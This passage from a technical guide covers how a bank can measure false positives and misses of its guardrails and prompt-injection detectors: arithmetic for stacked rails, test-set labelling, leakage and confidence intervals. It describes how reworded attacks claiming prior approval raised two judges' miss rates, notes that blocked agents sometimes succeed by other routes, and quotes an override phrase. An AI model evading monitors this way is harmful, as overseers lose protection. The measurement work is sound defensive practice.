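These changes take almost no effort, but they don't fix a detector that is poor at distinguishing attacks from records. With the field names removed and the false positive rate held to 1%, PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of AgentDojo injections and ProtectAI v2 caught 13.2%.

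### From flagged outputs to stopped tasks

If a detector flags each harmless output independently with probability f, all n harmless outputs of a task pass with probability (1 − f)^n. The detector therefore stops the task with probability 1 − (1 − f)^n.

AgentDojo has 339 outputs and 97 tasks, or about 3.5 outputs per task, which allows a rough test of the formula on three detectors with similar rates.

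| Detector | Outputs flagged | Tasks stopped, by the formula | Tasks stopped, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 71.4% | 69.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |

The formula's estimate is close for ProtectAI v2 and too high for the other two. False alarms that cluster in the same tasks could explain the gap, because a second false alarm has no effect on a task that has already stopped. Differences in task length could also explain it. If half of the tasks had one output and half had six, the average would still be 3.5, but a detector with independent errors at a 30% rate would stop 59% of tasks rather than the 71% given by the formula.

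The comparison between detectors is better evidence because all three read the same outputs, so differences in task length affect them equally. Prompt Guard 1 flagged the most outputs but stopped the fewest tasks, 52 compared with 67 for ProtectAI v2. Its false alarms therefore probably cluster within tasks, perhaps because one task often returns several similar records.

Longer tasks need a much lower false-positive rate per output. If a rail wrongly flags 1% of outputs and its errors are independent, it would stop 3.5% of tasks with 3.5 outputs and 16.5% of tasks with 18, the longest chain of calls in AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder set of tasks that average 7.1 steps, and the same rail would stop about 7% of them.

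Their tasks also include legitimate instructions in the retrieved text, which AgentDojo mostly lacks. One example is a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. ProtectAI's detector and PIGuard could not tell these instructions from attacks, and the agent completed almost no tasks with either in place. Prompt Guard 2 let too many attacks through. The letters that the bank's customers upload are full of legitimate instructions ("sign the enclosed form and return it by Friday"), so false-positive rates on that channel may be higher than the near-zero rates in Liu's study.

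### What happens after a flag

Liu's figures count the tasks affected by a false alarm, but not all of these fail, because an agent can sometimes find another way to finish. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, ran a small agent through 949 AgentDojo episodes with planted attacks, first without a check and then with a small model that checked every tool call before it took effect. The check cut successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of all calls. The agent's already low task success rate fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded, it fell from 26.4% to 16.3%.

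Blocking can also lead the agent to do something worse. In a paired rerun of 389 episodes, 34 attacks succeeded only without the check and five succeeded only with it. A replay of fixed tool calls can't reveal cases like those five, because the agent can't react to being blocked.

A false alarm does less harm when the rail's response is milder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a scanner for a coding agent's tool outputs that adds a warning to suspicious text instead of removing it, and reminds the agent of what the user asked for. The drawback is that the agent still reads the attack.

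Asking the user to confirm is another option, but people stop reading such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which 1,053 paid participants each saw one clearly dangerous command among routine approval requests. Only 13.6% refused it, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

### A content guard on an agent's instructions

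A bank's existing general guard model may not fully cover its agent. Ray tested Llama Guard 3 on a hand-made set of 60 tool calls, where it caught 85% of violations and wrongly blocked 9% of permitted calls. On AgentDojo material, it caught 54% of injections with a false-positive rate of 10%.

Ray's result isn't comparable with Liu's, because Ray's injections were 35 attacker instructions without the tool outputs around them, and the harmless items were the 97 user requests. The drop is still easy to understand, because Llama Guard 3 checks for harmful content. An instruction to book the most expensive hotel in Paris contains none, and is an attack only because it didn't come from the user.

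A rail can detect that kind of attack only if its input identifies the source of the text and it can use that information. Ray tested this with 123 pairs of identical tool calls. In one version the user had given the instruction, and in the other, unauthorised version it had arrived in a tool's output. A 3-billion-parameter model gave the unauthorised version a higher risk score in 15 pairs and the same score in the other 108. A 7-billion-parameter model gave it a higher score in 116 pairs.

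### When any flag is enough

The formula for outputs also applies to several rails that read the same message. If five rails each flag 2% of harmless messages, their errors are independent, and the system acts on any single flag, then together they flag 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%, of harmless messages. A team that tested each rail separately would have found each result acceptable and missed the combined rate.

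Ray gives limits that hold however the errors are related. The combined rate is at least the highest single rate and at most the sum of the rates, here 2% and 10%. Independence is therefore close to the worst case when rates are this low. A team can also stay within a total budget by dividing it among the rails, for example by allowing five rails 0.2% each to meet a 1% budget. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, likewise notes that each threshold has to be stricter when any flag counts.

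The retail bank's threat model allows its five scanning rails false-positive rates of 0.1%, 0.5%, 0.1%, 1% and 1%. If each rail reads one text per exchange, at most 2.7% of harmless exchanges, or 1,350 of the 50,000 a day, will set off at least one rail. If the assistant retrieves three payment records instead of one, the limit rises to 3.7%. Most of these flags would not lead to a refusal.

Stricter thresholds catch fewer attacks, so if adding a rail means tightening thresholds to limit false positives, the new rail has to catch more attacks than the tightening loses. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) compares combinations of monitors for misaligned model behaviour with the total false-positive rate fixed at 1%. A single guard model caught 38.8% of failures, and an ensemble of guard models caught 37.0%. Pairing the guard model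 with a perplexity detector, which works in a different way, caught 43.1%.

Leong found a larger benefit with 49 machine-optimised attacks that had already fooled one classifier. Llama Guard flagged 37 of them and another moderation model flagged 46, but the attacks had targeted only the first classifier. In a separate test with two closely related classifiers, an attacker with access to the internals of both evaded the pair on 11 of 20 prompts.

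### Requiring rails to agree

A team can instead act only when two or more rails flag the same text. The table assumes independent rails that each flag 2% of harmless messages and catch 80% of attacks.

| Rule for acting | Harmless messages flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| One rail flags | 2% | 80% |
| Either of two flags | 4.0% | 96% |
| Both of two flag | 0.04% | 64% |
| At least two of three flag | 0.12% | 90% |

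Acting when two out of three rails flag something looks better than using a single rail on both counts, but the gain depends entirely on the rails making independent mistakes. Three rails that always made the same mistakes would perform like one. Real rails' mistakes partly overlap, and attackers can increase the overlap. Ray tried a dozen rewordings, most of them claims of prior approval or something similar, on 34 attacks. The rewordings raised one judge's miss rate by 45 percentage points and a larger judge's by 64. When a flag from either judge was enough to act, the miss rate still rose by 41 points, so the second judge added very little protection.

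Requiring rails to agree before blocking makes sense only when they look for the same threat. If the bank blocked only text that both its personal-data scanner and its injection scanner flagged, it would block almost nothing.

Anthropic checks its coding agent's actions in two stages and blocks an action only if both flag it. The first stage is fast, gives a yes-or-no verdict and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model reasons about the case at length in the second stage. Adding the second stage cut the false-positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4% on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

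Even at a 0.4% false-positive rate, a session with 50 checked actions would have about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block if the errors were independent. Anthropic's agent receives the refusal as a tool result and tries another approach, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. The system returns control to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

Requiring two injection scanners to agree before flagging a customer's message suits the bank, which tolerates up to 20% misses and 0.1% false positives there. If their errors were independent, two scanners that each caught 90% of attacks and wrongly flagged 3% of harmless messages would meet both limits together, though neither would alone. For replies that might reveal a money-laundering report, where the bank tolerates only 1% misses, a flag from either of two guards should be enough to send the reply to staff.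 In both cases the developers have to run the two rails on the same messages and measure their combined error rates, because they can't tell from the separate rates how often both rails make the same mistake.

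## How is a test set for one deployment built and labelled?

To measure a rail's errors, the bank needs texts for which it already knows the right decision. It must measure each kind of error on a different kind of text, so it needs separate sets rather than one large file.

### Four sets to keep apart

| Set | What it can estimate | What it can't estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of real traffic | The false-positive rate that users will meet | The miss rate, because it contains too few attacks |
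| Routine requests written by experts before launch | A provisional false-positive rate | The rate on real users' messages |
| Hard-benign examples (harmless texts that look like attacks or violations) | How often the rail fails on difficult harmless texts | How often it blocks ordinary users |
| Violations, grouped by threat | The miss rate for each threat | Any false-positive rate |

The traffic sample has to come from messages as customers sent them, before any rail acts. If the bank sampled only the messages that its current scanner let through, it would miss the customers whom the scanner wrongly blocks. For the same reason, the developers should test an output rail on a sample of the model's unfiltered drafts. A sample spread over several weeks will include paydays and perhaps an outage. If ten of every 50,000 daily messages are hostile, a random sample of 5,000 will contain one attack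 on average. The developers have to find and remove any attacks, or correct flags will count as false positives.

Before launch there is no traffic, so the staff who answer the bank's phones can write routine requests, using call notes and searches from the bank's website. The 649 normal business queries in the Bloomberg study were a set of this kind. A rail that flags 5% of such requests is plainly not ready, but one that flags none may still do badly with customers, because staff know the products' proper names and seldom write angrily.

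Hard-benign examples include the customer's question about a letter telling her to ignore previous instructions. Suppose a scanner flags 40% of such messages and 0.05% of all other harmless ones, and one harmless message in 500 is hard-benign. The false-positive rate for customers is then 0.13%. If the developers pooled 500 hard-benign examples with 4,500 ordinary messages, they would measure about 4%, roughly 30 times too high. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2* page lists a false-positive rate of 3.2% for Meta's classifier on NotInject, a public collection of harmless prompts that contain typical attack words. That figure is useful for comparing scanners but doesn't predict how often one would wrongly block messages at a bank.

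Pooling results for different threats can hide a failure. Suppose a scanner misses 5% of 400 typed jailbreaks and 60% of 100 instructions hidden in payment references. The pooled miss rate is 16%, which is below the bank's 20% limit for typed attacks, but the 60% miss rate for hidden instructions is far above the bank's 10% limit for those.

Precision on a test set depends on how many violations the developers collected. The general model that had a precision of 0.16 on ToxicChat reached 0.47 on another of NVIDIA's test sets, where about a third of the messages were harmful. But the published figures imply that it wrongly flagged nearly half of the harmless messages there, a larger share than on ToxicChat. The bank should calculate precision from the two error rates and its own base rate.

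A test set that contains only violations favours rails that block too much. Red Hat (2026) gives the extreme case, a one-line function that blocks every prompt and scores 100% on such a set. Accuracy can be almost as misleading on a set that mixes violations with acceptable prompts. In Red Hat's test, a pattern rule was 51% accurate on a mixture of public prompts. The published rates imply that about 57% of those prompts should have been blocked, so the function that blocks everything would have scored higher than the rule.

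### Finding realistic violations

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, built a guardrail called AI Guard for its own AI agents. *Evaluating our AI Guard application to improve quality and control cost* (Mola, Guo and Potts) describes a dataset that combines attack scenarios written by security engineers with anonymised records of the company's internal agents. The written scenarios provided volume, and the records added unusual cases that the scenarios had missed.

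In one false positive, a user asked for help with maths, and AI Guard flagged Python code in the model's explanation as attempted code injection. A team concentrating on attacks could easily leave such harmless text out of its test set. The bank could copy the method, but a trial among its own employees would produce few messages like those from worried customers.

The test set needs example violations for each row of the bank's threat model. Security staff can write the typed attacks and insert instructions into the results of replayed tool calls. For investment advice, the developers can have the assistant draft answers to real questions about savings and keep the drafts that break the rule. These will resemble future violations more closely than examples invented by a compliance officer.

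GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* recommends synthetic cases for filling gaps, not for replacing realistic data. GitHub was testing a language model that filters out false alarms about passwords and keys left in code. A list of such strings would have tested whether the model recognized their formats, but not whether it could classify one inside a real program. Similarly, a list of card numbers is a poor test of the bank's personal-data scanner, which has to work on whole replies.

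Detection measured on a fixed set of attacks is an upper bound on detection in use, because attackers adapt.

### Writing down the rule

People can't label consistently from a category name alone. NVIDIA's *Evaluation Methodology* advises experts to write each policy in simple sentences or numbered rules, which help both human annotators and models. In its example, an assistant for employees must not engage with toxic content, except for questions about harassment at work. Without the exception, an annotator could reasonably mark a victim's question as a violation.

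The bank's policy on investment advice might begin like this:

1. A reply breaks the rule if it recommends buying, selling or keeping an investment.
2. A recommendation counts even when the reply presents it as what other customers do.
3. Explaining what a fund is, or quoting its fees, is allowed.
4. Ordinary savings accounts are not investments.

Under rule 2, "Many customers your age choose our growth fund" is a violation. "Our growth fund has the lowest fees of the three" is still unclear, because it quotes fees but also steers the customer. The policy should include borderline cases like these, each with the decision and the reason.

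Labels in public datasets follow someone else's policy. In one public dataset in Red Hat's test, a prompt that asks the model to end its answer with "- Shakespeare" is labelled a jailbreak, but the bank has no reason to refuse that request. GitHub's team reviewed the labels on outside examples and changed those that didn't fit its own definition.

### What the annotators need to see

Records from a live product can be unreliable as labels because they often show what somebody did with a case rather than what was true. GitHub found that developers closed alerts because the alert was wrong, but also because they had already replaced the password, accepted the risk or wanted to get on with their work. These outcomes can look the same in the product's data. The bank will have the same problem if staff clear a flag because the customer has hung up.

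GitHub also found that context was sometimes missing or cut short, and that real code contained distractions. When asked about one string, the model might explain its verdict on a different string nearby whose name sounded more like a password. Test examples with only one candidate string would not have revealed this problem. The bank should therefore test its guardrails on texts in the same form they receive in production, including field names and clutter.

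Annotators often need more context than the rail gets. "Your balance is £212" is a correct answer or a data breach depending on whose balance it is, so the annotator has to know which customer had logged in. To label a reply, they need the question and the earlier conversation, and to label retrieved text, they need to know who could have written it. If the right label depends on information the rail doesn't get, the rail's mistake still counts as an error, but the bank may need access control there instead of a scanner.

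### Two annotators and a measure of agreement

Two people should label each text without seeing each other's labels or the rail's score, because seeing a score of 0.97 will sway anyone who is unsure. For example, two compliance officers could independently label 200 draft replies about savings and investments.

| | Second officer: advice | Second officer: allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First officer: advice | 24 | 8 | 32 |
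| First officer: allowed | 16 | 152 | 168 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

The two officers agree on 176 of the 200 replies, or 88%. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because both officers allow most replies. The usual way to correct for this is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

The first officer marks 16% of replies as advice and the second marks 20%. If they assigned labels at random at those rates, they would both say "advice" for 0.16 × 0.20 = 3.2% of replies and both say "allowed" for 0.84 × 0.80 = 67.2%, so they would agree on 70.4%. They actually agree on 88%. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance divided by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which is (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704) = 0.59.

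Whether a kappa of 0.59 is high enough depends on what the labels are for. Measured against the first compliance officer's labels, the second officer misses 8 of 32 violations (25%) and wrongly flags 16 of 168 allowed replies (9.5%). The bank wants a guard that misses at most 10% of violations and wrongly flags at most 1% of allowed replies, so the second officer would fail both limits. Until the officers agree more closely, the bank can't tell whether any guard meets them.

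Kappa is harder to interpret when violations are very rare. If two people label 1,000 ordinary messages and each marks three as hostile, with only one in common, they agree on 99.6% of messages but have a kappa of 0.33. If they had two in common, kappa would be 0.67. It is better to measure agreement on a set with many violations and borderline cases, and to publish the full table of how the two people's labels compare along with kappa.

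A third person, preferably whoever owns the policy, then decides how to label the 24 disputed replies, a step called adjudication. If most of the disputes are about comparing fees, the policy needs another rule, and the officers have to relabel any earlier replies it affects. The third person should also check some replies on which the officers agreed, since two people can make the same mistake, as the crowdworkers who misread African American English probably did. A few cases may have no defensible label, and the bank should count those separately rather than force one on them.

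### Labels made by a model

Labelling thousands of messages twice is expensive, so teams often use a language model to do it. GitHub treats the model's labels as predictions that may be wrong. It recommends accepting them automatically in clear, low-risk cases and having people review cases that are uncertain, disputed or important. People should also check a sample of the model's high-confidence labels.

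NVIDIA suggests running the judge several times on the same data and sending the cases where its labels differ to a human annotator. This catches some errors with little human labelling, but it misses mistakes that the judge makes on every run, so NVIDIA also recommends comparing the judge's labels with human labels for each policy.

People checking the judge's labels should look at texts it passed as well as those it marked as violations. Suppose a judge labels 500 of 5,000 replies as investment advice and the other 4,500 as allowed. Officers who can't see those labels check 200 replies from each group, and agree with 90% of the "advice" labels and 95% of the "allowed" ones. At those rates, the judge caught 450 violations (90% of 500) but missed 225 (5% of 4,500), which is a third of all violations despite the high agreement.

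Using a judge from the same model family as the rail is risky because both may make the same mistakes, which would then count as correct decisions. Human review can introduce a similar bias if the developers recheck only the labels that disagree with the rail, because every correction will then improve the rail's score.

### Keeping the answers out of the test

Leakage means that information from the test reaches the process that sets up the rail, which makes the results look better than they should. Paraphrases are a common cause. If a developer writes one attack, rewords it ten times and splits the collection into two halves at random, the chance that all eleven versions land in the same half is about one in a thousand. Developers should give each original a family number and keep the family together, including translations and harmless counterparts. Texts filled in from one template also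 belong together, as Xiao's test of an email rail showed.

The bank needs to divide each set it uses into three separate portions. The developers use the first to write instructions and fix faults, the second (the calibration set) to choose the threshold, and the third for the final test. If they adjust the threshold after seeing the final result, they have used the third portion for calibration and need new texts to repeat the test. Taking the final traffic sample from later weeks than the calibration set will also show how well the threshold works as customers' questions change in ordinary ways.

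Mola and colleagues used one dataset to train and test AI Guard's models, and they don't describe how they divided it. Datadog also adds unusual records from production to its evaluation data. That is a good way to stop old faults from coming back, but a collection that grows this way stops resembling ordinary traffic. The bank should keep such records in a set separate from the random sample.

Leakage can also happen before the bank buys the scanner, if the vendor trained it on the public data that the bank uses for testing. Mozilla.ai's *Benchmarks & Model Cards* has a field for marking such results as contaminated. Its example is a detector that the company deepset trained on its own prompt-injection dataset and that was then tested on the same dataset. On the library's *Prompt Guard 2* page, that field is blank for all three test results, but the model may still have been trained on the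 test data. Red Hat found that a small classifier caught 82% of attacks in its public mixture but doesn't say whether the classifier had been trained on any of them.

The bank can ask the vendor for a list of training data and search the list for the bank's test texts and close variants. If the vendor won't provide a list, privately written texts are the safest test. The bank should then check whether the contract lets the vendor keep the texts it scans, because the vendor could use them to train the next version.

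### Using customers' messages

A bank's chat logs contain names, balances and sometimes news of a divorce or a death. Before anyone samples the logs, the bank's privacy staff should agree on why the messages are needed, who may read them and when the bank will delete them. Annotators can work inside the bank's own systems, and the developers may need to export only the scores and labels. Sending the logs to an outside company's model for labelling also discloses customers' data to that company.

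Removing personal details can change the test results. A scanner may score a message full of "[NAME]" and "[ACCOUNT]" differently from the original, so invented names and numbers in the right format are usually better substitutes. The developers can score a few hundred messages before and after replacing the details to see whether the scores change. The replacement certainly matters for the personal-data scanner, which looks for those details. Testing that scanner requires either invented customers with complete records or the original messages in a secure system.

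### What the evaluation tools measure

NeMo Guardrails has a command for testing moderation rails. By default, it takes 50 prompts from a file called harmful.txt and treats them all as harmful, according to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.evaluate.cli.evaluate*. Running it unchanged therefore measures the detection rate but not false positives. To measure false positives, a team has to supply a file of harmless prompts and switch the "split" setting from "harmful" to "helpful". If the team changes only the file, the command will presumably count wrongful blocks as successes.

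NVIDIA gives the same default of 50 prompts in its guide to the evaluation commands, and its *Release Notes* for 0.24.0 and 0.24.1 list no change to the command. pepy.tech's download statistics page, *nemoguardrails*, dates release 0.25.0 to November 19, 2026. Anyone using that release should confirm the defaults in the command's help text.

NVIDIA's early results show why both files matter and a test should record errors separately. With one GPT-3.5 model as the judge, the rail blocked 78% of harmful prompts and allowed 97% of helpful ones. With Gemini 1.0 Pro, it blocked 63% of harmful prompts, while another 36% made the model return an error. Counting those errors as blocks would have raised the detection rate to 99%.

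NeMo's second tool tests the whole application. According to NVIDIA's *Evaluate Configuration*, the team writes policies and sample conversations with the expected behaviour, and a person or a model judges whether each response complies. The result is a compliance rate, which is similar to accuracy. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* reports that, in a test with 215 conversations, detection of policy violations rose from 75% with no rails to 98.9% with three kinds. The baseline shows how much the model's own instructions already achieve. NVIDIA reports no separate figure for wrongful refusals.

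OpenAI's *Guardrails Evaluation Tool* has no built-in test set, so users must supply their own. Each text has a true-or-false label for every rail, so "My email is john.doe@example.com" can be labelled a violation for the personal-data rail and harmless for the moderation rail. The tool can also feed a conversation to a rail one turn at a time, which is useful for testing attacks that build up gradually.

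| Tool | Labels the team supplies | Main results | How to get the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo moderation command | One label for the whole file | Share of prompts handled correctly | Run it on a harmless file with the split set to "helpful" |
| NeMo policy evaluation | Policies and expected behaviour | Compliance rate, delay, computing use | Count the harmless requests refused |
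| OpenAI Guardrails | True or false for each rail | Precision, detection rate, F1; AUROC in benchmark mode | Count the flags on harmless texts |
| EvalHub, in Red Hat's guide | Block or allow for each text | Accuracy, plus precision and recall for each label | Subtract "allowed recall" from one |

EvalHub, an open-source testing platform, comes closest to reporting both error rates directly. In Red Hat's test, the small classifier allowed 97.7% of harmless prompts (its "allowed recall"), so its false-positive rate was 2.3%. The pattern rule had a false-positive rate of 3.3% and caught only 17% of attacks.

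NeMo's and OpenAI's tools test rails set up in their own libraries, and Red Hat's guide uses EvalHub to test NeMo rails. A bank that combines rails from several vendors would probably do better to write its own short script that saves each text's label, its score from every rail, and the versions of the rails and dataset.

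## How precisely can the two error rates be measured?

If the bank's scanner flags 10 of 1,000 harmless messages, its measured false-positive rate is 1%, but another 1,000 messages could easily have produced 6 flags or 15. A 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated so that 95% of the ranges from many repeated tests would contain the true rate.

### Intervals for a measured rate

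The textbook interval for a measured rate p from n items is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 0.4% to 1.6% for the bank's scanner. This formula works poorly when errors are few. If the scanner flags nothing, the interval has zero width, which implies that the true rate is exactly 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests and found that the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

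They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The exact binomial interval, also called Clopper–Pearson, is usually a little wider than it needs to be, which makes it the safer choice when the bank has to show that a rail meets a limit. The free Python library SciPy calculates both.

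| Result | Wilson interval | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 1,000 harmless messages flagged | 0.5% to 1.8% | 0.5% to 1.8% |
| 10 of 100 attacks missed | 5.5% to 17.4% | 4.9% to 17.6% |
| 40 of 400 attacks missed | 7.4% to 13.3% | 7.2% to 13.4% |

Testing with four times as many attacks makes the confidence interval about half as wide. Very small tests are nearly useless because their intervals are so wide. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied the automatic quality check on a coffee chain's ordering assistant in *Catching One in Five*. The check caught two of the nine recurring faults that a human reviewer had found in one batch of conversations, so the Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from 6% to 55%.

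All of these intervals assume that the developers fixed the threshold before they looked at the test messages.

### When the scanner makes no mistakes

Suppose the scanner flags none of 300 harmless messages. If its true false-positive rate were p, the chance of that result would be (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the bank can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%. In general, after no errors in n items, the upper limit is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. (The limit is about 1.2% if the 5% risk of error is split between both ends of the interval, as in the table above.)

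The bank's limit for wrongly refusing typed messages is 0.1%, so it needs a test in which the scanner flags none of 3,000 harmless messages. Even a scanner with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, would probably fail, because it would flag 1.5 of the 3,000 messages on average and have only a 22% chance of flagging none. With a larger sample, a scanner could flag a few messages and still pass.

| Flags allowed | Harmless messages needed to show a rate below 0.1% | Chance that a scanner with a true rate of 0.05% passes |
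|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% |
| 2 | 6,300 | 39% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% |

The developers should choose a row before they start. If they keep adding messages until the result happens to pass, they will approve bad scanners too often.

The same arithmetic applies to misses. The bank tolerates a 1% miss rate for replies that reveal a money-laundering report, so to show that it meets this limit, the guard would have to catch all of 300 such replies. People would have to write most of them, and writing 300 usefully different ones is a lot of work. For a 10% limit, the guard would have to catch all of only 30 violations.

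### Many messages from one customer

The formulas assume that each message is independent of the others. But the customer whose letter tells her to ignore the previous instructions may reword her question several times after a refusal, and the scanner will probably flag most of the versions. Ten flags from her therefore provide less evidence about the scanner than one flag from each of ten customers.

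If each customer in a sample sends m messages, and the results for two messages from the same customer have a correlation of r, then n messages are equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. For example, 3,000 messages from 300 customers, ten each, with a correlation of 0.2, are equivalent to about 1,070 independent messages. If none is flagged, the upper limit is 0.28% instead of 0.1%. At a correlation of 1, each customer's ten messages count as one, and the limit is 1%.

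The standard error is the usual measure of a result's uncertainty, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for it that accounts for correlations in the data. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, this formula gave a standard error about three times the ordinary one, so the questions provided only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones.

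Miller's formula works only if the test produces some errors. If the scanner flags nothing, the data can't show how correlated each person's messages are, so it is safer to count people instead of messages. A pilot in which 50 employees send 3,000 messages without a flag would then support only the claim that the error rate is below about 6%. Bowyer and colleagues also found that Miller's type of interval was too narrow in small tests.

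A random sample of 5,000 from a million messages will contain few repeat customers, so the problem arises mainly in pilots and in samples from a single day. It also arises with attacks, because ten rewordings of one jailbreak are closer to one independent test than to ten.

### Nine correct flags out of 509

Even precisely measured error rates can be misleading about how many flagged messages will be harmless. If ten of the bank's 50,000 daily messages were hostile, a scanner with a 1% false-positive rate and a 90% detection rate would flag about 500 harmless messages and nine hostile ones. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are hostile, would be 9 out of 509, or 1.8%.

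Catching all ten attacks would raise precision only to 2.0%. Cutting the false-positive rate to the bank's limit of 0.1% would raise precision to 15%. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.02%, or one harmless message in 5,500.

This argument comes from Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), which is about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers log 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. A false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would produce about 100 false alarms a day, so even if the detector caught both intrusions, about 2% of its alarms would be real. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, it would need a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

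Axelsson expected security staff to stop paying attention long before that, and thought that even one false alarm for every real one might be too many. The evidence came from control rooms in places such as power stations and paper mills, because nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

### Why misses are harder to count

False alarms are easy to find because they are all among the flagged messages. Over 20 days the bank receives a million messages, and the scanner flags about 10,000. Staff can read all of those, or a random sample, and count the harmless ones. They hardly need to read any to estimate the false-positive rate, because almost all traffic is harmless and the rate is therefore close to the share of messages flagged, about 1%.

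The missed attacks are among the 990,000 messages that passed. If the scanner catches 90% of attacks, it misses about 20. A random sample of 3,000 passed messages would contain 0.06 of them on average, so reviewers would almost certainly find none.

The bank's reviewers therefore divide the passed messages by score. They read 1,000 of the 10,000 that scored just below the threshold and find two hostile ones. They also read 2,000 of the other 980,000 and find none.

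| Messages over 20 days | Number | Read | Hostile found | Estimated hostile | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | All | 180 | 180 | 180 |
| Passed, just below the threshold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 20 | 63 |
| Passed, lower scores | 980,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 1,470 |

The best estimate is 180 attacks caught and 20 missed, or 90% detection. But by the rule of three, finding none in 2,000 messages is consistent with a rate of up to 0.15%, or 1,470 attacks among the 980,000. In that case the scanner would have caught 180 of 1,670, or 11%. The bank can't confirm 90% detection from this review, or be sure that it receives only ten attacks a day.

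Reading more messages would help only slowly. To show that the low-scoring messages contain at most 20 attacks, reviewers would have to read 147,000 of them and find no attacks. At ten seconds per message, that would take about 400 hours.

### Sampling by score

Dividing the messages by score still helped, because it turned up two attacks that a random sample would probably have missed. But the reviewers have to weight what they find. They read one in ten of the messages just below the threshold, so each attack found there counts as ten. An attack found in the low-scoring group would count as 490. If the developers ignored the weights and scaled up from two attacks in 3,000 messages, they would estimate 660 misses instead of 20.

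The weights also make the estimate sensitive to individual messages. A single attack among the 2,000 low-scoring messages would raise the estimated number of missed attacks from 20 to 510 and lower the estimated detection rate from 90% to 26%.

Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, tested this kind of sampling on 1.7 million online comments. A simple keyword filter was about 95% accurate but caught only a third of the toxic comments. Compared with random sampling, score bands cut the number of human labels needed to estimate the share of toxic comments among those that passed by up to half. A poor scoring model makes the method less efficient but doesn't bias the estimate, because people judge each sampled comment and the sample includes comments from every band. However, 4.1% of the comments that passed were toxic, about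 2,000 times the share of missed attacks in the bank's example, so the bank would still have far too much labelling to do even if score bands halved it.

Pinterest uses a continuous version of the method to estimate what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which picks posts with a probability that rises with their views and risk score, then divides each result by that probability. A small constant added to every score keeps low-scoring posts in the sample. In three policy areas, using the risk score made the sample 6 to 11 times richer in violations.

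Favouring high scores too strongly can widen the interval. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling in proportion to the score made the interval 46% narrower than ignoring the score did. Sampling in proportion to the score's fourth power made the interval almost three times as wide as sampling in proportion to the score itself, because the rare low-scoring violation then carried a very large weight.

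A standard rule, which *AB/BA analysis* (2022) applies to voice-activated devices, is to read from each band in proportion to its size multiplied by √(p(1 − p)), where p is the expected rate of violations. Suppose the bank expects two attacks per 1,000 messages just below the threshold and one per 100,000 among the rest. The rule assigns about 380 of the 3,000 readings to the first band and 2,620 to the second. Reviewers will find fewer attacks this way, which may frustrate them, but most of the uncertainty is in the larger band.

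The bands can be based on scores from a detector other than the scanner under test. Scores from 0DIN's scanner bunch up near 0 and 1, so an attack that it misses may well score close to 0. A second detector that works differently can find some of these attacks. Suppose a language-model judge catches 80% of the scanner's 20 misses and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless messages. If the bank ran it on all 990,000 passed messages, it would flag about 1,000. People could read those in a few hours and find 16 attacks. This would give the bank a reliable minimum for the number of misses. The bank would still know little about the maximum, because attacks that both detectors miss would be among the other 989,000 messages.

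*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) shows how slow it can be to find true violations. Its reviewers read both flagged and unflagged records to find more of them but still struggled to reach their target of 100, and their detection estimates had wide intervals.

### Planted attacks

The bank can also send its own attacks through the live system from test accounts. It knows how many it sent, so it doesn't have to search for the misses. If the scanner misses 30 of 300 planted attacks, the Wilson interval for its miss rate is 7% to 14%, a far narrower range than reviewers could get by reading traffic.

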